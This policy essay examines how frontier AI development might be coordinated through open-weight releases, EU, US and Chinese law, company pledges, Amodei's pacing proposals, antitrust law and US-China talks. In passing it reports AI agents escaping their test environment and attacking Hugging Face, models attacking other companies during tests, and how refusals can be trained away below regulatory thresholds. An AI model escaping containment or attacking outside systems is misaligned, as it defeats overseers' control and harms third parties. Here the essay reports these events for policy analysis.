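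Even a few months' lead can be useful. In April 2026, without any agreement requiring it, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of releasing it generally. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3, which also had strong hacking abilities, arrived less than five months after Mythos Preview.

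The defenders still had to get their fixes to users. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

To last longer, an agreement would have to include the followers or hold them back. The leaders can slow the followers somewhat without their consent by guarding model weights better, making distillation harder and asking their government to restrict chips. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. But DeepSeek has responded to the shortage by adapting its software to Chinese-made chips from Huawei. Measures to hold back the followers also make Chinese companies less willing to sign any agreement, so the leaders might gain a few months but lose a partner they will need later.

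It is easier to bring the followers into an agreement while they are few. In late 2026 an agreement could cover most of the developers near the frontier by adding Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Amazon to the leading American companies. According to the cost table, a capability that costs a billion dollars now would cost ten million in about 1.7 to 4.2 years. After that hundredfold fall, an agreement might have to cover universities, mid-sized companies and dozens of governments, each of which could also misjudge the risks on its own.

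### The case against openness, and the case for it

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer might then be able to win only by skipping any precaution that slowed it down. In his earlier race model with Armstrong and Shulman, research that helped a bitter enemy cut the leader's lead from 0.4 to 0.1 would also lower the leader's safety level by 0.3.

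Bostrom expected openness to have mostly good short-term effects and thought it might prevent a small group from monopolising the benefits of AI. He did not conclude that openness was bad, and he looked more favourably on openness about safety methods and goals, which does not necessarily help rivals catch up.

Openness might weaken the motive to race. A company that expects a free equivalent of its model within four months can charge a high price only until then, so investors might give it less money to build the next model. There is little sign of this so far, since the leading companies have kept raising and spending more.

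In July 2026, Hassabis warned that open models could have dangerous hacking, biological and nuclear abilities within 18 months. He was concerned more with misuse than with racing. His timeline may have been too optimistic for hacking. Fasano and colleagues wrote that open models with dangerous hacking abilities had arrived by September, although Barry's figures suggest that GLM-5.3 was still well behind the best closed models. The biological and nuclear part of the forecast runs until early 2028. Hassabis also told Axios that the large companies' own future models would bring risks.

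Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known case for open models in his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that more people could scrutinise an open model and that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also thought that China would probably steal closed models, so keeping them closed would mainly deny them to America's friends. If he was right about theft, closing models helps coordination less than it seems to. But a spy agency that steals a model has every reason to keep it to itself, whereas publishing the model also gives it to criminals.

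Meta has since become less consistent about publishing its models' weights. Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, its most capable model at the time, without publishing the weights, but in August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. Meta may have withheld Muse Spark's weights for safety, to earn money from an expensive model, or both.

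Chinese developers have their own commercial reasons to release open models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage and that publishing helps attract talented people. A company that is behind also gives up less by publishing, because few customers would pay it a premium. This could change if it caught up. Alibaba built its reputation on open models, but it sells access to its larger Qwen 4 without releasing the weights.

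Many people outside these companies benefit too. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants on a phone with no signal. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models protect people from a government that might interfere with their access to information. The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June gives this argument some support, because nobody could have switched off a downloaded model.

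Defenders can also use open models against hackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

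In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed that critics should measure how much harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models and search engines. They found that existing research was not enough to show this for most kinds of misuse. The standard is fair, and the later tests of hacking partly meet it. But it suits a decision about one model better than a decision about a policy, because the total added harm can be large even if each release may add little to the one before.

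Most of these arguments for openness do not address the claim that it makes coordination harder. That claim is fairly well supported, because published weights reach people whom no agreement among developers can bind. Someone can accept it and still favour openness, for example because they fear permanent rule by a few companies or governments more than they fear a race. Openness could also lead to disaster even if it had no effect on racing, for example if a published model helped someone make a pathogen.

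Whether openness does more harm than good depends mainly on what the model can do. A model that diagnoses cassava disease is clearly worth publishing, but scrutiny and low cost would not justify publishing one that let a small group kill millions. GLM-5.3 is harder to judge because it can help both attackers and defenders. Governments could allow most open models and ban only those above some level of danger, but Moonshot and Z.ai would have to accept the same limit as OpenAI and Anthropic.

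## How far laws and company pledges reach

By December 2026 neither China nor the United States had a law banning the most dangerous open models. The European Union and a few American states regulate part of what frontier developers do, and the companies have promised to do more. How much these laws and pledges achieve depends on their regulatory reach, meaning the set of developers, models and activities that a rule covers and that its enforcer can affect. To judge a rule's reach, one can ask whom it covers, whether it applies to training, internal use or release, what brings a model under it, and what the enforcer can do to violators.

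### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act covers any company that supplies a general-purpose AI model to the European market, wherever the company is based. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the company's basic duties are to keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

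The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. These developers must search for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack, even if they publish it under an open licence.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on AI models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion.

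California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation but can't block a release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too.

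A million-dollar penalty is small for a company that spends billions on chips, so the state laws depend more on publicity. A company that breaks its own published plan also breaks the law, and its staff may notice.

There is no comparable federal law. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Amodei wanted the tests to be compulsory, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted them to cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House called in the leading companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules but kept the rules private.

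David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, compared an AI licensing agency to the offices where Americans queue for a driving licence. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the agency would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises an administration proposal that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) describes a bill from two Democratic senators that would instead create an AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Congress had passed neither the proposal nor the bill by early December.

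China's main rules on generative AI date from August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They are fairly strict about what a chatbot tells its users, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public, so they don't cover a training run, a model that a laboratory keeps for its own use, or weights that someone downloads in Brazil.

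| Rule | Developers covered | Activity | Trigger | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Suppliers to the EU market | Mainly release, with continuing duties | 10^25 operations for the heavier duties, or designation by the Commission | Restricting the model, fines of 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Mostly those with revenue over $500 million | Release, plus reports on internal use | 10^26 operations | $1 million per violation |
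| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | 10^26 operations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| US federal review | Volunteers | Release | The company's consent | None |
| China's 2023 measures | Services for the Chinese public | Public use | Offering the service | Suspending the service |

### What regulators have done so far

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. One went to the developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies. If the answers are inadequate,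 the office can evaluate a model itself.

cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those questioned, after both admitted that their models had attacked other companies during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, thought that some companies' warnings about human extinction might be marketing. But she added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, was still drawing lessons from these first questions in December, and no fine is publicly known to have followed.

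In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). But the strongest action any government took against a frontier developer in 2026 was the June order under export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models within hours. A government that wants to act quickly may have more power under old national security law than under any law written for AI, although such an order comes with no published standard for companies to meet.

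China's internet regulator has acted against far more products than either. In 2025 it said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI apps and other products in one campaign against misuse. The campaign targeted problems such as unregistered services and face-swapping, so it is weak evidence of whether Beijing would restrain a frontier laboratory.

### How a dangerous model can escape these rules

Both the EU and California use training compute as a rough sign of danger. This has the advantage that developers know the figure before training begins. But the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling, while the thresholds stay fixed. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well as GPT-5, used too little compute to reach even the lower European threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is above the European threshold but below the Californian one, and the DeepSeek model that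 equalled its score is below both.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but someone first has to notice that it is dangerous.

Both laws also leave out some improvements made after the main training run. They count additional training by the original developer, but not better software tools around the model or letting it reason for longer before it answers, since these involve no training. If another company modifies the model, the Commission's guidelines treat that company as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25, far more than anyone needs to train away its refusals.

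Distillation barely registers at all. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, that it produces. If a model with 100 billion parameters produces ten billion tokens of answers for a copy to learn from, this takes about

2 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 2 × 10^21 operations

That is one five-thousandth of the European threshold. Training a copy of the same size on those answers takes perhaps three times as much computation. The copy benefits from the enormous amount of computation used to train the original, but none of it counts towards the copy's own total. To address this, the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

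Amodei would use capability thresholds instead. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that a qualified agency such as CAISI would set them, and that regulators could block training or deployment if a model passed one without matching improvements in safety. He has not proposed specific levels. This approach seems better in principle because capability is what regulators care about. But developers can't test a model before it exists, so they can't be sure in advance which training run will cross a threshold. A sensible law might use compute to decide which models to test, then use the results to decide what their developers may do.

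Rules that begin with release have a bigger gap. The AI Act's preamble excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if these aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect anyone's rights. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, but that is easier to apply to a model being prepared for release than to one used only internally. The worst incident of 2026 came from an internal model. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 95% of the roughly 1,200 agents that escaped from their test environment at OpenAI in July ran on an internal research model. Hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face. California's rules do address internal use, but their definition of a critical incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, and nobody was hurt in the July incident.

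The European Commission could fine Z.ai for publishing an unsafe open model, and perhaps make European websites stop hosting it, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. It would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no money, staff or customers in Europe. The same is true of any developer that moves its servers and business outside a regulator's jurisdiction.

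### Whether access to a market is enough

European rules can influence what companies do elsewhere, because few ambitious companies want to give up 450 million fairly rich customers. If a company must meet those rules to sell in Europe, and making a separate product for everyone else is expensive, it may follow them everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It should apply fairly well to AI, because training a second frontier model just for Europe would make little sense. When a company tests a model or protects its weights to satisfy the European Commission, people outside Europe benefit too.

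OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign it in 2025. Restricting a model to certain users can be hard. In June, Anthropic cut off everyone's access in order to cut off foreigners. Restricting access by country is easier than by nationality, and in 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from Europe while releasing them elsewhere.

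The effect also weakens as compliance gets more expensive. Suppose a company earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe. It will put up with testing and paperwork that cost much less than that. If the EU ordered it to stop training larger models for a year while its rivals carried on, the company might lose its place at the frontier, and it would probably give up the European market instead. A developer that gives its weights away has less to lose from the start. Rules tied to market access can therefore make companies considerably more cautious about their products, but they are unlikely to halt the race.

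### Promises made before they were expensive

Companies have made promises in areas the law doesn't cover. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety policies and say which risks they would consider intolerable. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The pledge is broad, covering development as well as release, and its signatories include some Chinese companies. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

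METR counted 12 companies with published policies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, was not one of them. xAI produced a draft on time but missed its own deadline for the final version. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it published the safety information. Google denied this, and no one had the authority to decide who was right.

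Anthropic's pledge was stronger. In 2023 it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. There is a serious argument for the change, since a careful leader that pauses can give a careless follower a better chance of winning, as Roussel and colleagues' model shows. But a promise that holds only if competitors are also careful, or far behind, is unlikely to restrain anyone in a close race, when restraint would matter most.

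After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and stopped some work on Astra. Anthropic also paused some of its work after its models had broken into other companies' systems. These pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes slow down alone, but they were short, and each company decided for itself when to start again. Both had newer flagship models on sale by the end of November.

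Some of the pressure came from inside the companies. Staff called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and said he did so partly because AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Letters and resignations don't bind companies, but companies compete for these employees and so have a reason to listen to them.

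Amodei thinks this competition has a real effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some candidates cite the practice because they want the job. He also objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

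### Amodei's plan and his rivals' answers

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

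He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access.

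Altman agreed with the idea of pacing and said OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Hassabis endorsed a variation on the plan, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he also thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding them back would not stop AI researchers from using a model to build its successor, or stop a model from attacking outsiders during a test.

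None of the three agreed to a date, a limit or a penalty. Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's *Global Times*, which described the plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance.

Anthropic has begun working with the evaluators. If they can see training as it happens, they are the best check that any of these promises offers. But thezvi reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets them see everything an employee sees, because both companies have trade secrets to protect. Evaluators who find something alarming can also only report it, whereas bank supervisors, the precedent Amodei gives, are backed by a regulator.

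Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A leading company gains from a slowdown that preserves its lead, which is a reason to want someone else to set the terms but doesn't show that the slowdown would be a bad idea.

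### Competition law and a joint slowdown

Even willing companies might break the law by agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a plan to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research protect only part of such an agreement, so Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver.

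*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) cites a European precedent. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. A court might take into account that AI companies would be agreeing to take more care, whereas the carmakers agreed to offer less protection than they could. But both are agreements by competitors to hold back a technology.

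A lawsuit soon followed. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September that the suit accused the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could hurt paying subscribers. The public evidence showed little more than that their chief executives had endorsed an essay. But a successful antitrust plaintiff in the United States can recover three times the damages, so even a weak case gives company lawyers reason to worry.

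Officials were unsympathetic to an antitrust exemption. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, thought a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind a waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

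Others think antitrust law already allows the cooperation that safety requires. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. The division's current head offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Officials also have a model in a 2014 statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats.

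The two sides are partly talking about different things. Telling a rival about a security flaw is almost certainly legal, but the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether rivals may agree to delay a training run or a release, which is what pacing would require. So competition law hinders the one kind of agreement that could get the companies out of their race. They may still slow down individually or jointly ask Congress to slow them all down. A law would be safer than an exemption from competition law, because a public agency would decide when the slowdown should end, and companies could not use the slowdown as a cover for keeping prices up.

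### The White House accord

The administration preferred a pledge from the companies. On 29 September Trump signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Kumari's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and try to make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor will check the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board will oversee the arrangement.

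The White House's four-point AI accord applies during training, so it goes further than a rule about releases. But it doesn't limit how capable a model can be or how fast companies can improve one. It names no common auditor or method of testing. It covers six companies, none of them Chinese. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

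Officials and companies met on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Its board committee will aim to meet by then too. The Seoul commitments produced less in the same amount of time. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may not learn what the auditor finds.

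### Six weeks, fourteen days

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei went further than the accord, arguing that self-regulation was not enough and proposing a law for frontier companies. They would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. States could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

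He also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied in January. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued.

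Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training or will see when it starts. Its strongest evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's prospectus, where a false statement is a serious legal risk. Anthropic had already told prospective shareholders there in October that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. It also warned them that safety measures could slow it down relative to its competitors. But Anthropic kept releasing models it had already trained, so customers and investors saw little sign of a slowdown.

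Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September.

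Even that assumes the wait adds to the time between model generations. A company that filled the wait with other work, such as building data centres or using its previous model for research, would lose less. And if Anthropic waits while OpenAI and Google don't, the main effect may be to change which company leads.

Amodei still considers a complete pause impossible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first. As thezvi points out, this is an objection to a pause that leaves China out. He would like Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

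## What governments have agreed so far

A pause that included everyone would need governments, because no company can bind a foreign rival. Governments have been meeting about advanced AI since 2023 and have agreed on quite a lot, but most of it requires little of them. The table sorts the forms of coordination by how much each government gives up.

| Level | What governments do | What each gives up |
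|---|---|---|
| Talking | Meet and exchange views | Almost nothing |
| Shared science | Test models or assess the evidence together | Some control over the official view of the risks |
| Incident warnings | Tell each other when something goes badly wrong | Secrecy about accidents |
| Common standards | Require the same tests or safeguards | The freedom to have looser rules |
| Limits on development | Keep every developer below an agreed level | The chance to get further ahead, or to catch up |
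| Joint ownership | Build and control the systems together | An independent programme |

The order is approximate. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a real limit, ending nuclear weapons tests in the atmosphere, while keeping their weapons research secret from each other. Legal force is also a separate matter, since a binding treaty can require much less of governments than an informal promise does.

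### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, the British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to keep meeting and to support shared scientific research. The summit led to an international report on AI safety. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and about 30 countries nominated advisers to it.

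At the Seoul summit in May 2024, twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions, and to have proposals ready for the next summit. China took part but did not sign. This is the closest any summit has come to a limit on development, because governments would need such thresholds to set one.

The statement issued in Paris in February 2025 left out the thresholds. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government thought the statement was too vague about global governance and said too little about national security.

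The United States, Britain and China endorsed a declaration at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, along with more than 80 other countries and international organisations. The declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and it sets up voluntary projects such as a shared collection of safety tools. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

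Since the Seoul summit, the declarations have gained signatories but contained weaker commitments. One reason is that most of the newer participants don't build frontier models and care more about getting access to AI than about slowing it down. That priority is reasonable, but it makes the number of signatures a poor measure of progress towards restraining the few countries that are racing.

### Scientists, the United Nations and one treaty

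Nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in late 2025. Its members test the same models together and compare methods, because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they set up a test differently. If the institutes agreed on the same tests, governments could later write those tests into common standards. China has never been a member, but British and American testers were able to examine Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, together in 2026 without China's help because the model's weights were public.

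The United States has also become less willing to support shared science. It backed the first edition of Bengio's report in January 2025 but not the second, a year later.

The United Nations includes many countries that other AI initiatives leave out. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven leading international initiatives on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence but doesn't recommend policies, and neither body deals with military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

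China has put forward its own plans, none of which would limit what Chinese developers may build. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, and his government published an action plan for global AI governance. The plan supports common safety standards, but much of it concerns computing infrastructure, open-source AI and help for developing countries. President Xi Jinping has since proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

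The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only treaty among these efforts. Its signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan, but it binds only those that ratify it. Parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, and give people a remedy if it harms their rights. They may choose how to apply these duties to private companies. The convention exempts national security and most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it would have done little to regulate the internal OpenAI model behind the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

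### Washington and Beijing before September 2026

Agreements among other countries can have only a limited effect on a race whose leading developers are American and Chinese. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covered only the use of AI, so both countries remained free to develop whatever they liked, and it had no means of enforcement. But both governments had a strong interest in keeping it, since neither would gain from a nuclear war started by a faulty program.

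They were less willing to accept broader rules for military AI. At a conference in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, led by China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks candid, in-depth and constructive, terms diplomats usually use when little has been settled. Trump and Xi then met at the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

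### Two texts and an undefined incident

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the US and Chinese governments' separate published accounts of what they had agreed. According to the White House, the two countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". According to the Chinese account, they had agreed to establish a China-US AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both accounts mention a channel for communicating about incidents.

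The differences between the two texts are small. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept calling it AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's separate account of the talks, Xi told Trump the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. More importantly, neither text limits what anyone may develop.

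Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear how serious an incident must be to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line.

The United States and the Soviet Union made a more specific agreement on nuclear warnings in 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. An AI version could cover any system that had escaped its developer's control and entered computers in the other country. It would be useful if American AI agents got into Chinese infrastructure by accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher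 quoted in the same article, worries that Washington would then have no clear way to assure Beijing that it was not a deliberate attack.

Even with a clear definition, a government can warn only of what it knows, and a company would probably be the first to notice that its agents had escaped. A warning meant to prevent retaliation might have to arrive within a few hours, much sooner than American state laws generally require companies to report an incident. The other government also has to answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

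Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue for regular talks before they are needed. The American and Chinese armed forces show some signs of doing this. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and a working group on maritime safety met in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But a memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about it.

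### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was probably not the promised exchange. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had read the White House text as referring to the leaders' meeting, but United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a separate session for 27 November, to be prepared through the trade talks. On 24 November, the Chinese news site Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month, in a picture caption for the legal scholar Gilad Abiri's essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

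By early December neither government was known to have announced a result, so it is unclear whether the session on the 27th took place. It may have been held quietly, but if it was postponed, the two governments missed the only deadline they had set.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, said that time had been too short in September and that specific problems would wait until November. It suggested that China and the United States agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report. If both governments agreed on these points, the channel would become much more useful.

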